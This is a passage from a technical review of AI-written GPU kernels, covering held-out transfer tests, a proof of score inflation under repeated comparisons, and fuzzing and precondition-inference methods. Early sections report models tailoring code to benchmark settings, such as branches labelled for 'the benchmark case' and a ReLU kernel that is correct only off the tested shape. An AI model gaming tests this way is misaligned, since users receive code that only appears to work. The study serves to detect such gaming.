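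The held-out configuration also changes the prime modulus, so the relative speed of 0.90 doesn't measure the effect of that branch alone. When Gallego repeated the search, Opus found a kernel that doesn't test for d = 2. It was 5.3 times as fast as the starting kernel on the tested configurations but again slower on the held-out one, at about 0.89 times the starting kernel's speed. Further runs showed that this slowdown came from the change in modulus. Opus had rewritten the multiplication for the tested prime and left the multiplication for the other prime unchanged.

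Carry-less multiplication is binary long multiplication in which the columns are added without carrying. Apple's GPUs have no instruction for it, so a kernel has to build it from simpler operations. Opus rewrote a routine for 64-bit numbers so that each thread fills a table with 16 multiples of one number, then works through the other number four bits at a time. The compiler inserts a copy of this routine wherever the kernel calls it, which makes 3 copies per thread for the tested 128-bit numbers and 15 for the held-out 256-bit numbers. With 15 copies, a thread runs out of registers and has to keep values in slower memory, and the kernel runs at about a third of its original speed.

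Nothing in this code refers to the configuration, and Opus never mentions the 256-bit case in its reasoning over ten rounds, so "recognizing" the benchmark overstates what the kernel does. The kernel relies on a hidden assumption about how many copies of a routine the compiler will insert. The original speedup may also have been luck, since in a repeat of the search all ten candidates were correct but slower than the starting kernel.

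In the bucket-scatter task, each point goes into one of 65,536 buckets according to 16 bits of a random number, and the kernel adds up the points in every bucket. The tests use uniformly distributed numbers, so most buckets get very few points. In the held-out data, a single bucket gets about 38% of the 16,384 points. Gemini's kernel gives each bucket to one thread, so one thread has to add more than 6,000 points one after another, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02.

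Opus solved the same task with a shared list that has room for 1,024 matches and a slow path for when the list overflows. The crowded bucket overflowed the list, and the speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18. This is still above the threshold of 1.05, so the kernel counts among the 37 that transferred.

### Kernels that passed because the task disclosed the held-out setting

Three of the Metal-ZK task descriptions revealed the held-out configuration by mistake. For example, the description for the encryption scheme Kyber lists the modulus as "3329 or 8380417", and the larger number is the held-out one. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate routine for each modulus. Across the three tasks, four final kernels contained a branch specifically for the held-out setting, and all four passed. Because the descriptions had disclosed that setting, these passes don't show how the kernels would handle one that the description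 left out.

Gallego then ran each of these tasks again with every model, once with the disclosure and once without it. Everything else stayed the same.

| Task | Model | Held-out speedup, disclosed | Special branch | Held-out speedup, withheld | Special branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak hash | Opus | 14.03 | no | 15.95 | no |
| Keccak hash | Gemini | 14.30 | yes | 11.01 | no |
| Keccak hash | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 | yes | 10.53 | no |
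| Kyber transform | Opus | wrong | no | 2.29 | no |
| Kyber transform | Gemini | 0.54 | no | 2.17 | no |
| Kyber transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | yes | 0.68 | no |
| Hash chain | Opus | 17.43 | no | 16.82 | no |
| Hash chain | Gemini | 16.33 | yes | 20.32 | no |
| Hash chain | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | no | 20.79 | yes |

All four special branches disappeared when the task description no longer gave the held-out setting. One new branch appeared, in GPT-5.5's hash chain. The held-out length there is 32 bytes, a standard size that a model can guess, and GPT-5.5 had tuned the code for every length. The difference between four branches in nine runs and one in nine could be chance. Stronger evidence comes from the other two tasks, where the unusual held-out constants appeared in a kernel only when the description had supplied them.

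The effect on transfer is much less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego points to GPT-5.5 on Kyber, where the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 when the description omitted the modulus. But on the same task, Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from wrong results to a speedup of 2.29. One pair of runs isn't enough to separate the effect of the disclosure from the usual variation between searches. That variation is large, since two Kyber kernels failed here under the same conditions in which all three had passed in the main experiment.

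### How firm the 30% is

The rate depends on what counts as a failure.

| What counts | Number out of 53 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every improvement that did not transfer | 16 | 30% |
| The same without the two that had no room to improve | 14 | 26% |
| Those 14 and the four that passed because of a disclosure | 18 | 34% |
| Wrong results only | 2 | 4% |

The most suitable count for hidden assumptions is 14. Reaching 18 requires assuming that all four cases with a disclosed setting would have failed without the disclosure, but three of the same four combinations of task and model still transferred when Gallego withheld the setting.

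If the 53 improvements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 30% would run from 18% to 44%, and for the 4% from 0.5% to 13%. They aren't independent, because they come from only 21 tasks and up to three of them share a held-out configuration. In seven tasks, all three models' kernels transferred, while in the magnet simulation neither of the two improvements did. Treating tasks as independent units widens the first interval only slightly, to about 16% to 44%. These intervals don't account for one person having chosen all the held-out configurations. There would probably have been fewer failures with settings closer to the tested ones, and more with settings further away. All the measurements also come from a single type of chip.

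Timing noise is also a concern, at least in the older suite. In a heat-equation task from Gallego's earlier paper, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 ever beat the starting kernel, so the final comparison timed that kernel against itself. The ratio should have been 1, but it was 0.86 for one model and 0.82 for the other. With errors that large, the drop from 1.09 to 0.88 in the magnet simulation could also be noise.

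Counting only kernels whose score at least doubled avoids this problem. There are 28 of these, and seven (25%) failed to transfer. None of the seven reached 1.05 on the held-out configuration, so noise can't explain the failures, and none belongs to the harmless group. The overall rate therefore doesn't depend on the marginal cases.

The causes in the table come from an AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, which had to cite specific code or measurements for each verdict. A second AI auditor graded 21 kernels without seeing the first verdicts and agreed on 15. It judged Opus's magnet and fluid simulations harmless, which would lower the count from 14 to 12, or 23%. The auditors also classified the carry-less multiplication and Gemini's sumcheck kernel, where the model had added no branch of its own, differently, although they described the same mechanism in both.

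The earlier paper supplies 21 of the 53 improvements and seven of the 16 failures, so it can't serve as independent confirmation. It does show how easy it is to read too much into a few runs. From the ten scientific tasks, Gallego concluded that Opus tended to lose correctness and GPT-5.5 tended to lose speed, while Gemini was the most robust. But in the cryptographic suite, four of Gemini's 11 improvements failed, including that suite's only wrong result. Across both suites, 6 of 19 improvements failed for Opus, 4 of 17 for Gemini and 6 of 17 for GPT-5.5. These rates are too close to rank the models.

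The earlier paper also describes the score, a geometric mean over three sizes, as hard to game by overfitting to one size. Opus's magnet simulation is a counterexample. It ran at 0.96 times the original speed on both larger grids but scored 1.13 overall, which implies it was nearly 1.6 times as fast on the smallest.

In the sampling task, Gallego praised GPT-5.5 for writing a version of the kernel for 24 dimensions, the held-out number, as well as versions for 8, 16 and 32. The kernel has a general path for other numbers of dimensions, but the held-out test ran the version written for 24, so the test did not measure how well the general path would work for 20, for example.

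### How far repeated comparisons can inflate a score

The August paper also addresses how far a measured score can drift from the true score when a search reuses the same tests. Suppose the evaluator draws N test instances at random and scores each program by its average on them. The program's true score is its average over all instances that could occur. The search needs at least one bit of information per round, namely whether the new program beat the old one.

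After k comparisons there are 2^k possible sequences of answers. If one fixes the search's own random choices, each sequence leads to a definite next program, so the search could propose at most 2^(k+1) different programs in all. That list exists before anyone draws the test instances. For any single program on it, a large gap between measured and true score is very unlikely, and adding up these small probabilities gives a limit for the whole list. With a probability of at least 1 − β, no proposed program's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

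$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

With ten comparisons, three test instances and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which guarantees nothing because no score can be wrong by more than B. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 test instances, or about 67,000 if each round returns three exact speeds, as in the kernel experiments, instead of a single bit.

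The formula limits how bad things can get, and a second result shows that a search can come close to that limit. The second result assumes that programs can distinguish m equally common kinds of instance, and that their scores can be higher or lower by an amount σ on each kind, in any combination. Gallego calls this assumption *richness*. A kernel can meet it by reading its parameters at run time and branching on them.

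The search sorts the m kinds into pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does better on one kind and worse on the other, and compares it with a neutral program. The answer shows which kind is more common in the test set. After m/2 comparisons, the search builds a program that does well on the more common kind in every pair and badly on the other. Since all kinds are equally common outside the test set, the program's true score is no better than the neutral program's. Its measured score is higher on average by at least

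$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

provided that m is at most N/4. As the number of comparisons k is m/2, the inflation grows as the square root of k/N, just as in the upper limit. Four times as many comparisons allow twice the inflation.

Suppose there are 48 test instances of 12 kinds, scores range from 0 to 100, and σ is at its maximum of 50. Each kind occurs four times on average, but in a typical pair of kinds, one occurs two or three more times than the other. Six comparisons are enough to exploit these chance differences. The theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least about 3 points, and the average in simulations was 14 points.

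The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs of both results, taking two standard inequalities as given. The results apply only loosely to the kernel experiments, which use three fixed configurations instead of a random sample and so fall outside the range where the second theorem applies. The kernels also exploited features shared by every tested configuration, such as d = 2, rather than accidents of sampling, so a larger sample of the same configurations would not have helped. The theory proves only that a search could inflate its score this way, though Gallego presents it as a proof that gaming is "inevitable". In the experiments, 70% of the improvements transferred.

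Another theorem covers programs that can only check for particular values, as in `if (d == 2u)`. If the instances are spread over about 100,000 problem sizes, a program with branches for a few of them gains almost nothing, because those sizes rarely come up. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that treats all small sizes alike, or to one that relies on evenly spread data, as Gemini's bucket scatter does.

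### Whether selection is enough without intent

Gallego argues that selection pressure alone produces this behaviour, "without requiring intent", since no prompt asked for it. But the models' own explanations fit this claim badly. Opus introduced its sumcheck branch with "Specialize the d=2 fast path (the benchmark case)". In one simulation, GPT-5.5 justified a special path for size 256 by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

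The prompt included the scoring formula, and labels in the feedback, such as `poseidon2_t3_B4K`, revealed parameter values. In these cases, the model used this information to deliberately tailor its code to the benchmark, and selection then kept that code. This doesn't imply an intent to deceive, and the model's explanations openly describe the tailoring. But the proposals were not blind variations like those that produced Thompson's circuits.

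Such kernels can also arise without many rounds of selection. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for complete kernels in a single reply, without feedback, and kept the fastest correct one of five. This procedure produced GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged at the benchmark's shape. The kernel computes ReLU correctly at any other shape, so a test that varies only the shape misses the error, but testing negative numbers at the original shape reveals it.

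The carry-less multiplication is the best evidence for Gallego's claim, since the model apparently never considered the case that went wrong. The August paper neither compares kernels from the loop with kernels that the same models write in one attempt, nor hides the parameter values from the model. Either test could show how much selection contributes in general.

It does cite *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) for a small evolutionary optimizer that gamed its score in the same way. Such an optimizer would be good evidence, because it has no knowledge of benchmarks. But as of May 2026, that paper describes a different system, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites the prompts and helper code that another model uses to program players in a simulated game. The search accepted 47 changes over 12 runs. Gallego inspected the final code from every run and found no gaming. Such an inspection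 would catch code that checks for a particular test setting, but probably not a dependence like the one in the carry-less multiplication.

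## Exposing assumptions by testing outside the original conditions

Gallego tested each finished kernel on one withheld configuration. A tester who suspects a hidden assumption can go further by changing one kind of condition at a time until the program fails. This works on any finished program and can show which condition the program depends on.

### The procedure, step by step

1. List the dimensions along which conditions can vary, such as each size, the number format, the range of values and the memory layout.
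2. Generate test cases along each dimension, including awkward and extreme ones.
3. Compare every output with a reference calculated in higher precision.
4. Shrink a failing case by reducing one size at a time for as long as it still fails, then compare it with similar cases that pass.

For square matrices, the textbook matrix multiplication from Martínez and Sorensen works only if the side length is a multiple of 32. Testing one size picked at random between 1 and 4096 would expose the fault about 97% of the time, but people usually test powers of two such as 256 or 4096, which pass.

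The tester should fill the output with NaN before each run, so that unwritten cells can't hold the right answer by chance.

Suppose the first failure occurs at 1000×1000. Shrinking leads all the way down to 1×1, where the program launches no blocks at all. That is the smallest failing case, but it suggests only that small matrices fail. The neighbouring cases are more informative:

| M | N | K | Cells in the output | Cells left unwritten |
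|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1,000,000 | 576 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 32 | 32 | 33 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 33 | 32 | 32 | 1,056 | 32 |
| 32 | 33 | 32 | 1,056 | 32 |
| 16 | 64 | 32 | 1,024 | 0 |

Changing K makes no difference, so the condition concerns M and N. Both work at 32 and fail at 33, but the last row passes with M equal to 16, which suggests that M×N must be a multiple of 1,024. Someone who tried only square matrices would have concluded that M and N must each be a multiple of 32, which is stricter than the program needs.

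The reference in step 3 has to be more accurate than the kernel. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from a gradient calculation in the 16-bit format bf16. The optimized kernel returned 0.001465 and PyTorch, the usual reference, returned 0.001816. A 64-bit calculation gave 0.001465, so the kernel was right and PyTorch was 24% too high.

### Sarkar's experiments with planted faults

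Sarkar automated these steps in a tool called gpuemu. For each operation, a short description names the dimensions and lists candidate sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1025. Inputs share these names, so the two matrices in a multiplication always have the same K. A stored seed determines every test case, so every failure can be reproduced.

The first of two studies from June 2026, *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested the tool on 24 kernels. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar had planted a mistake in each of the other nine, modelled on errors that language models are known to make, such as a missing square root or a missing factor of 0.5. In about 1,440 test cases, the tool flagged all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one more faulty kernel and its correct counterpart, and the verdicts were the same on five GPU models.

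One of the faulty kernels computes softmax. Like the averaging kernel from KernelBenchX, it fills empty places in a block with 0 (instead of minus infinity), and each one adds to the total. If the row length is a power of two, there are no empty places and the result is correct. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes, 6 of 10 with awkward sizes and none of 10 with round ones. The tool shrank the failure to a single row of three numbers. Three is the smallest length that isn't a power of two, so here the smallest failing case does point to the condition.

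In *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, Sarkar (2026) compared seven strategies for generating inputs, using 26 operations, 10 faulty and 16 correct. Sarkar ran every kernel eight times with each strategy.

| Strategy | Runs of faulty kernels flagged | Runs of correct kernels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
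| Boundary sizes only (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixed sizes and formats | 71% | 0% |
| Round sizes only (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |

Boundary sizes found the most faults without a false alarm. The clearest difference was on two faulty softmax kernels, which round sizes never exposed and boundary sizes exposed in 100% and 62% of runs. Overall, boundary sizes beat the mixed sizes by only five runs out of 80, and they did worse on a faulty attention kernel, exposing it in 25% of runs compared with 50%. That kernel omits the division by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, which has no effect when D is 1 and little effect when D is small. A good set of tests therefore needs large sizes as well as awkward ones.

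The false alarms in the first two rows come mostly from a defect in the checker, which rejected any output containing NaN even if the reference had NaN in the same place. The same rule also rejects faulty kernels that output NaN, whatever their actual fault, so the 99% is inflated too. Neither figure is much evidence of how useful extreme values would be with a better checker.

Planted faults can't show how often real kernels are wrong. Sarkar deliberately made nine of the 24 kernels faulty, and says the result isn't about the bug rate of any language model. Planted faults can rank test methods, but only if they are hard enough that some methods miss them. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran adapted versions of eleven strategies on the same 26 kernels, and every strategy caught all ten faults, even one that used five random inputs and a loose tolerance.

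### Thousands of faults and hundreds of published kernels

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, planted faults on a much larger scale. They took correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and altered them by fixed rules, for instance by deleting a barrier or ending a loop one step early. They kept the 7,384 faults that they had a valid input to expose. KernelBench's own five random inputs missed 16.9% of these.

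The benchmark missed 9% of arithmetic faults, 23% of boundary faults, 28% of synchronization faults and 79% of precision faults. It misses boundary faults because its sizes divide evenly, so the code for leftover elements never runs. Nearly half of the planted faults were arithmetic, and a different mix would have changed the overall miss rate.

Choosing inputs well mattered more than using many. Two selected inputs per task caught 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults that were not used to select the inputs.

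Li and colleagues also tested 838 published CUDA kernels written by language models, of which 548 passed tests on five random inputs. Testing those 548 on 32 random inputs of the same kind exposed errors in only three. Using 32 inputs spread over eight distributions exposed errors in 113, and using boundary values such as zeros and very large numbers exposed errors in 132. One of these kernels computes ReLU and overwrites its own input with the result, an error that is detectable only if some input is negative.

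With 32-bit numbers, 136 of the 548 kernels (25%) failed at least one test. For 95 of them, the only symptom was an error above the tolerance, and some of those errors may be ordinary rounding. Another 362 kernels failed only on 16-bit inputs, nearly all because they would not run. Counting these as faulty would raise the rate to 91%, but their publishers had not promised 16-bit support, so the higher rate would not show that the kernels fail at what they were written for. The main tests kept each kernel's input shape, so neither rate provides much evidence about size assumptions.

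Boundary values are riskier to use than boundary sizes. On Sarkar's 16 correct kernels, numbers close to the largest representable value triggered seven alarms.

A test should also confirm that it executes the new code. One kernel passed 24 tests because the program around it called only PyTorch's routines instead of the kernel. When Li and colleagues connected the custom code, it returned an array with three dimensions instead of four, and the next layer stopped with an error. Another program uses its own kernel only for inputs of up to 1,048,576 elements and passes larger ones to PyTorch. The task's input is above that limit, so tests at the task's size never run the kernel.

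### The contract-grade verifier

Shah and Shrestha turned the list of dimensions into twelve fixed checks, each for a property that a correct kernel should have. Two of them, on gradients and hardware limits, did not apply to the 2,638 accepted Triton kernels in their August 2026 audit. The other ten gave these results:

| Check | Failure rate where the check applied |
|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities appear where the reference has them | 34.2% |
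| Correct for zeros, very large and very small values, and long inputs | 23.6% |
| Correct at other sizes | 18.1% |
| Adds up 16-bit inputs in 32-bit precision | 13.8% |
| Rounding error within a calculated bound | 13.7% |
| Correct in 32-bit and both 16-bit formats | 11.3% |
| Treats numbers closest to zero as the reference does | 9.3% |
| Correct on an input that exposes a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
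| Identical output in five runs | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 1.8% |

Of the kernels, 62.1% failed at least one check, or 42.9% without the NaN and infinity check. 1,487 kernels passed KernelBench's usual test but failed the verifier, and only 14 did the reverse. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 clearly broken and eight wrong only under a strict tolerance, and set aside the other seven as out of scope. The 62.1% figure is therefore too high an estimate of the share of kernels that are broken.

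The third row is the most relevant to size assumptions. It may overstate the problem, since a kernel that is wrong at every size also fails this check. Shah and Shrestha's own correct kernels are little help in judging how often the check raises false alarms, because it applied to only one of the seven. But a second collection gave a similar figure. Of 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI's archive, 37 (17%) failed at other sizes.

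A failing case proves that a kernel has an assumption, but users may never violate it. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes a kernel that reads out of bounds if its length argument is negative, in a program that rejects negative lengths before it launches the kernel. This case lies outside both *E* and *U*. The cuFuzz tool therefore fuzzes whole programs, which also exposes faults that testing the kernel alone would miss, such as a program that ignores a failed CUDA call and launches the kernel anyway.

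### Race detectors

A *race* occurs when two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. Whether the result is wrong depends on timing, and testing with different inputs may not change the timing. A race detector checks the memory accesses rather than the result. NVIDIA's Racecheck, which caught the softmax kernel with the missing barrier, reports conflicting accesses that no barrier separates, even if the output is correct.

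Racecheck covers only the memory that a block's threads share, so it would miss the race between blocks in KernelBenchX's averaging kernel. It also checks only the accesses that happen in a particular run, so it can't detect a race in the code for leftover elements when the input size leaves none. It may raise false alarms on heavily optimized code, such as NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication.

Li and colleagues ran NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, the toolset that includes Racecheck, on the 778 of their kernels that it could execute. It reported errors or hazards in 50, including two in which no other test had found anything.

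Repeating a run can expose races in any kind of memory, but only if the timing changes between runs. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, 126 kernels each gave outputs that varied across five runs, though some of these differences may come from harmless rounding.

### Choosing a tolerance

The comparison with the reference needs a tolerance, and the right one depends on the input. Suppose a kernel adds up n products x_i y_i and each step has a relative rounding error of at most u (about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers). If the errors behave like independent random ones, the total error will very probably stay below about

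$$\lambda \sqrt{n}\; u \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i y_i|$$

where a larger λ makes false alarms rarer. The sum uses the products' absolute values. When positive and negative products nearly cancel, the result is close to zero but the unavoidable error isn't. An ordinary tolerance, which grows with the result, then rejects correct kernels.

Du and colleagues tested kernels with a fuzzer that draws values across six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They had reconstructed the fuzzer from Sarkar's first paper, but Sarkar's default range is only −10 to 10, so the result is better evidence about harsh inputs than about Sarkar's tool. Their remedy is to run every new test input on a known correct kernel first and discard the input if that kernel fails.

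For one kernel that computes gradients, Shi found that the smallest tolerance that accepts every correct version was 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 20 times as large, 0.125, on rows of numbers close to zero. Using the smaller tolerance on those rows would reject at least one correct version. Developers tend to respond to such false alarms by loosening the test. Shi estimates that in the histories of 11 kernel libraries, changes that loosened a tolerance were about 2.5 times as common as changes that tightened one. A test in vLLM, a library for running language models, allowed errors of 0.5 and missed a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory.

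One can also set a tolerance from measured errors. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each run of a correct kernel and set the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. On seven faulty kernels, this raised the share of runs flagged from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it also caused 20 false alarms in 1,882 runs of correct kernels, where the old tolerances had caused none. The method needs a correct kernel for every operation, and it still applies one limit to all inputs.

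Shi's tool calculates a separate limit for every number in the output, using error bounds like the one above. On 13 kinds of operation, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. Someone has to write down where the kernel may round and to which format, which makes the precision requirement a stated condition. A kernel that rounds more than this allows, like the Triton kernels that shorten their inputs to TF32, would probably fail even if its users could accept the lost precision.

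### Held-out settings that a search cannot guess

A kernel is harder to test while a search is still improving it, because the search can adapt to any information it receives about the tests. Gallego draws six rules for held-out tests from the kernel experiments, and the two most important concern secrecy.

A held-out test is informative because the setting played no part in the kernel's design. If the kernel does well there, it will probably do well at other settings that the search never saw. This reasoning no longer holds if the task description discloses the held-out setting. One task description named the hash variant SHAKE128 as the held-out case, and Gemini's kernel contains a branch for exactly the message length, block size and output length of that variant, so the held-out test measured only the speed of that branch.

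Keeping the setting secret doesn't help if it comes from a short public list. Standard hash functions come in a few fixed lengths, and standard encryption schemes use a few known moduli. A model can learn these values in training and write a tuned branch for each, so the held-out test measures how much of the list it learned. If users need only the values on the list, a kernel that handles all of them well is still a sensible specialization. For example, Opus tuned one hash kernel equally for all three widths in the task description, and the improvement transferred.

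There are many more possible sizes to test, but people and models favour powers of two. Gallego's held-out sizes, 192 and 1536, exposed two kernels with fast paths for powers of two. Both are multiples of 32, however, so neither would have exposed the fault in the textbook matrix multiplication. A prime such as 1531 would expose both kinds of assumption. Testers can also withhold a distribution of data, which leaves the kernel no single parameter to check for.

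Gallego's other rules are more practical:

- Measure speed as well as correctness, since most of the improvements that failed to transfer lost their speed, not their correctness.
- Don't rely on instructions in the prompt, which the sumcheck kernel obeyed to the letter.
- Search the code for conditions that compare a parameter with a constant, but don't stop there. This is cheap and finds such branches, but it would have missed the carry-less multiplication that ran out of registers.
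- Report the cause of each failure as well as the failure rate, since not every failure to transfer indicates a problem.

### Dimensions nobody varied and tests the search has seen

All these methods find a violation only if someone thought to vary the condition involved. Thompson's operational envelope for evolved circuits had the same limit. KernelBench-Verified added four hidden input distributions to KernelBench but did not change any sizes. Du and colleagues calculate that these distributions raised the share of planted faults caught by 4.0 percentage points, less than the 4.5 points from its tighter tolerance. Adding more distributions without changing the sizes would never run the code that handles leftover elements.

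Even a listed dimension can go untested. Sarkar's tool generates arrays with different memory layouts, but a Python program copies each one into the standard layout before passing it to the kernel. A kernel that ignores the layout would therefore pass the test every time.

Knowing what kinds of fault to look for helps a tester find them. Du and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs that would expose 1,154 faults the benchmark had missed. The model exposed 43% of these faults when told only that tests can miss subtle bugs. It exposed 61% when given a list of fault types and of safe input magnitudes, though it also had more attempts.

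Once a search receives the result of a test, that test becomes part of *T*, and the search may fit it like any other condition. Suppose the matrix multiplication fails at 33×33 and the search receives that result. A candidate that rounds the number of blocks up will pass the next round, but so will one that adds a slow special case for 33. Drawing new sizes in every round makes such special cases nearly worthless, but the search can still fit the range of sizes. If that range ends at 4,096, no test will include a matrix with 46,368 rows and columns, where M×N overflows.

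## Inferring preconditions and proving that they suffice

Testing can show that a program depends on some condition, but each test covers only one case, while a proof covers every case that meets its precondition. A person or a tool has to write down that precondition before attempting the proof, which makes a hidden assumption explicit.

### Learning a condition from examples

Alive is a language for the small rewrite rules that LLVM applies to a few instructions at a time. A rule has a source pattern, a target pattern and, if necessary, a precondition. Alive's checker asks an SMT solver whether

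$$\forall X, C:\; \varphi(C) \wedge d_s(X,C) \;\Rightarrow\; d_t(X,C) \wedge s(X,C) = t(X,C)$$

X stands for values known only at run time, C for constants visible to the compiler, and φ for the precondition. The source computes s and the target computes t, and d_s and d_t are true when the source and the target, respectively, have defined behaviour. The formula has the same form as the one in Sharma's superoptimizer, except that it makes undefined behaviour explicit.

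If the rule is wrong, the solver returns a counterexample, and the developer has to find a precondition that excludes that counterexample and every similar case. Menendez and Nagarakatte, in *ALIVE-INFER*, describe a proposed LLVM rule that merges two range checks into one. Alive rejected the first precondition, which had a single clause. After several revisions, the developer arrived at a six-clause precondition that is correct but excludes many constants for which the rule would work.

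Menendez and Nagarakatte's tool, Alive-Infer, finds preconditions automatically. Consider a rule that replaces the signed division X / C with a right shift of X by log₂C places, where log₂C is the position of the highest 1-bit in C. Shifting is much faster than dividing, but it rounds down, while division rounds towards zero. For example, −7 / 4 is −1, but shifting −7 by two places gives −2. The rule therefore needs a division that LLVM has marked "exact", which is a promise that there is no remainder. With four-bit numbers, which run from −8 to 7, the tool could proceed like this:

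1. It generates examples. Each example is a choice of C, and the solver decides whether the rule is right for every X. The tool picks some constants at random, gets others from the solver, and always tries 0, 1, −1 and the most negative number. It discards 0 here because division by zero is undefined.
2. It takes a few right and wrong examples and tries simple statements about C, the shortest first, until one separates them. If the sample contains 1 and 4 (right) and 3 and 6 (wrong), "C is a power of two" does so.
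3. It applies this predicate to all the examples. The predicate accepts −8, whose bit pattern 1000 has a single 1, although the rule is wrong there. The tool therefore looks for another predicate that separates −8 from the right examples, and finds "C > 0".
4. It combines the predicates into a formula that accepts all the right examples and none of the wrong ones: C is a power of two and C > 0.
5. It asks the solver to check the rule under this formula. Any counterexample joins the wrong examples. If the rule holds, the solver looks for a constant that the formula excludes unnecessarily, and any such constant joins the right examples. After either kind of addition, the tool repeats the process from step 2.

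| C | Is the rule right for every X? | X / C and the shift where they differ | Power of two | C > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | X = 6: 2 and 3 | no | yes |
| 6 | no | X = −6: −1 and −2 | no | yes |
| −1 | no | X = 1: −1 and 0 | no | no |
| −8 | no | X = −8: 1 and −1 | yes | no |

The solver finds nothing to add, so the formula is the weakest precondition. A person could easily have settled on "C is a power of two", which is wrong for one constant at each integer width.

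Evaluating a predicate can also be unsafe. For example, checking whether C₁ is divisible by C₂ could crash the compiler if C₂ is zero, so Alive-Infer records each result as true, false or "unsafe".

Which precondition is "weakest" depends on what preconditions can include. If the division isn't marked exact, the rule is always right only when C = 1, where it offers no benefit. The rule would also be right for C = 4 whenever X isn't negative, but Alive-Infer's preconditions can include only types and constants, so they can't express this.

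### Comparison with hand-written conditions

Menendez and Nagarakatte started with 417 LLVM rules written in Alive. Of these, 195 need no precondition, 41 rely on facts about run-time values, and seven use functions their tool doesn't support. They removed the preconditions from the remaining 174 and gave the tool 1,000 seconds for each. It found the weakest precondition for 133 rules and a correct but narrower one for another 31.

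The new precondition was weaker than the hand-written one for 73 of the 133 and equivalent for the rest. For example, one rule simplifies "a equals C₁ and a differs from C₂" to "a equals C₁". The hand-written condition was C₁ < C₂, but C₁ ≠ C₂ is enough.

Some of the 73 are not missed opportunities, because LLVM tries its rules in a fixed order and an earlier rule may already have handled the cases that a later rule's precondition excludes. Menendez and Nagarakatte found some preconditions that were too narrow even after accounting for this order, and reported them to LLVM's developers. They also warn that weakening a precondition can make two rules undo each other's rewrites forever, so that the compiler never finishes even though each rewrite is correct.

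For comparison, a simpler tool that tries whole preconditions in order of size found the weakest precondition for 114 rules. If there are about c^n formulas of size n, searching for a whole precondition made of two predicates of sizes m and n takes on the order of c^(m+n) attempts. Finding the predicates separately takes about c^m + c^n. With c = 10 and two predicates of size 3, that is a million attempts compared with 2,000.

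Rules that rearrange loops need a different kind of condition. *Automatic Synthesis of Weakest Preconditions for Compiler Optimizations* (Lopes, 2014) presents PSyCO, an earlier tool that also learns from counterexamples. According to Menendez and Nagarakatte, PSyCO uses a fixed set of predicates to build conditions about what code reads and writes, whereas Alive-Infer creates new predicates as needed. One of Lopes's examples is loop unswitching, which moves a test out of a loop so that the program performs it once instead of in every iteration. This is safe if the loop never writes to a variable that the test reads.

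PSyCO finds the weakest precondition its language can express, as long as the verifier it uses can decide every query. For example, a loop that overwrites a variable in the branch condition with the value it already had would be safe to unswitch, but a language that only records reads and writes can't express that exception.

### When the weakest condition is too long

A compiler evaluates a rule's precondition everywhere the rule might apply, so a long precondition slows compilation. It is also harder for a developer to read. Alive-Infer therefore also reports shorter, narrower preconditions and lets the developer choose.

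Menendez and Nagarakatte used the tool to generalize 71 of Souper's findings by replacing the specific constants with symbols. It found the weakest precondition for 51 and a narrower one for three more. Souper had found, for example, that a certain chain of comparisons on the lowest bit of a number always gives 1. With the four constants replaced by C₁ to C₄, the weakest precondition has seven clauses, most of them with two or three alternatives. A short version has only two clauses: C₃ is not zero, and C₄ has a 1 in at least one bit position where C₁ has a 0.

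The short version accepts 95% of the examples for which the rule is right, but it excludes the case that Souper had found, where C₄ is 0 and so has no 1-bits. The examples came from a generator, and two arbitrary constants will nearly always satisfy the second clause. Constants in real programs are often 0 or 1, so the 95% is a poor guide to how often the short version would apply in practice. Someone choosing between the two versions would need to count the constants that occur in real code.

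### Preconditions proposed by a language model

For a GPU kernel, the precondition has to cover array sizes and the number of threads as well as constants. In *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds preconditions and hints to a CUDA kernel, and VerCors, a program verifier, tries to prove that the kernel has no races and never accesses memory out of bounds. If the proof fails, the model revises its annotations.

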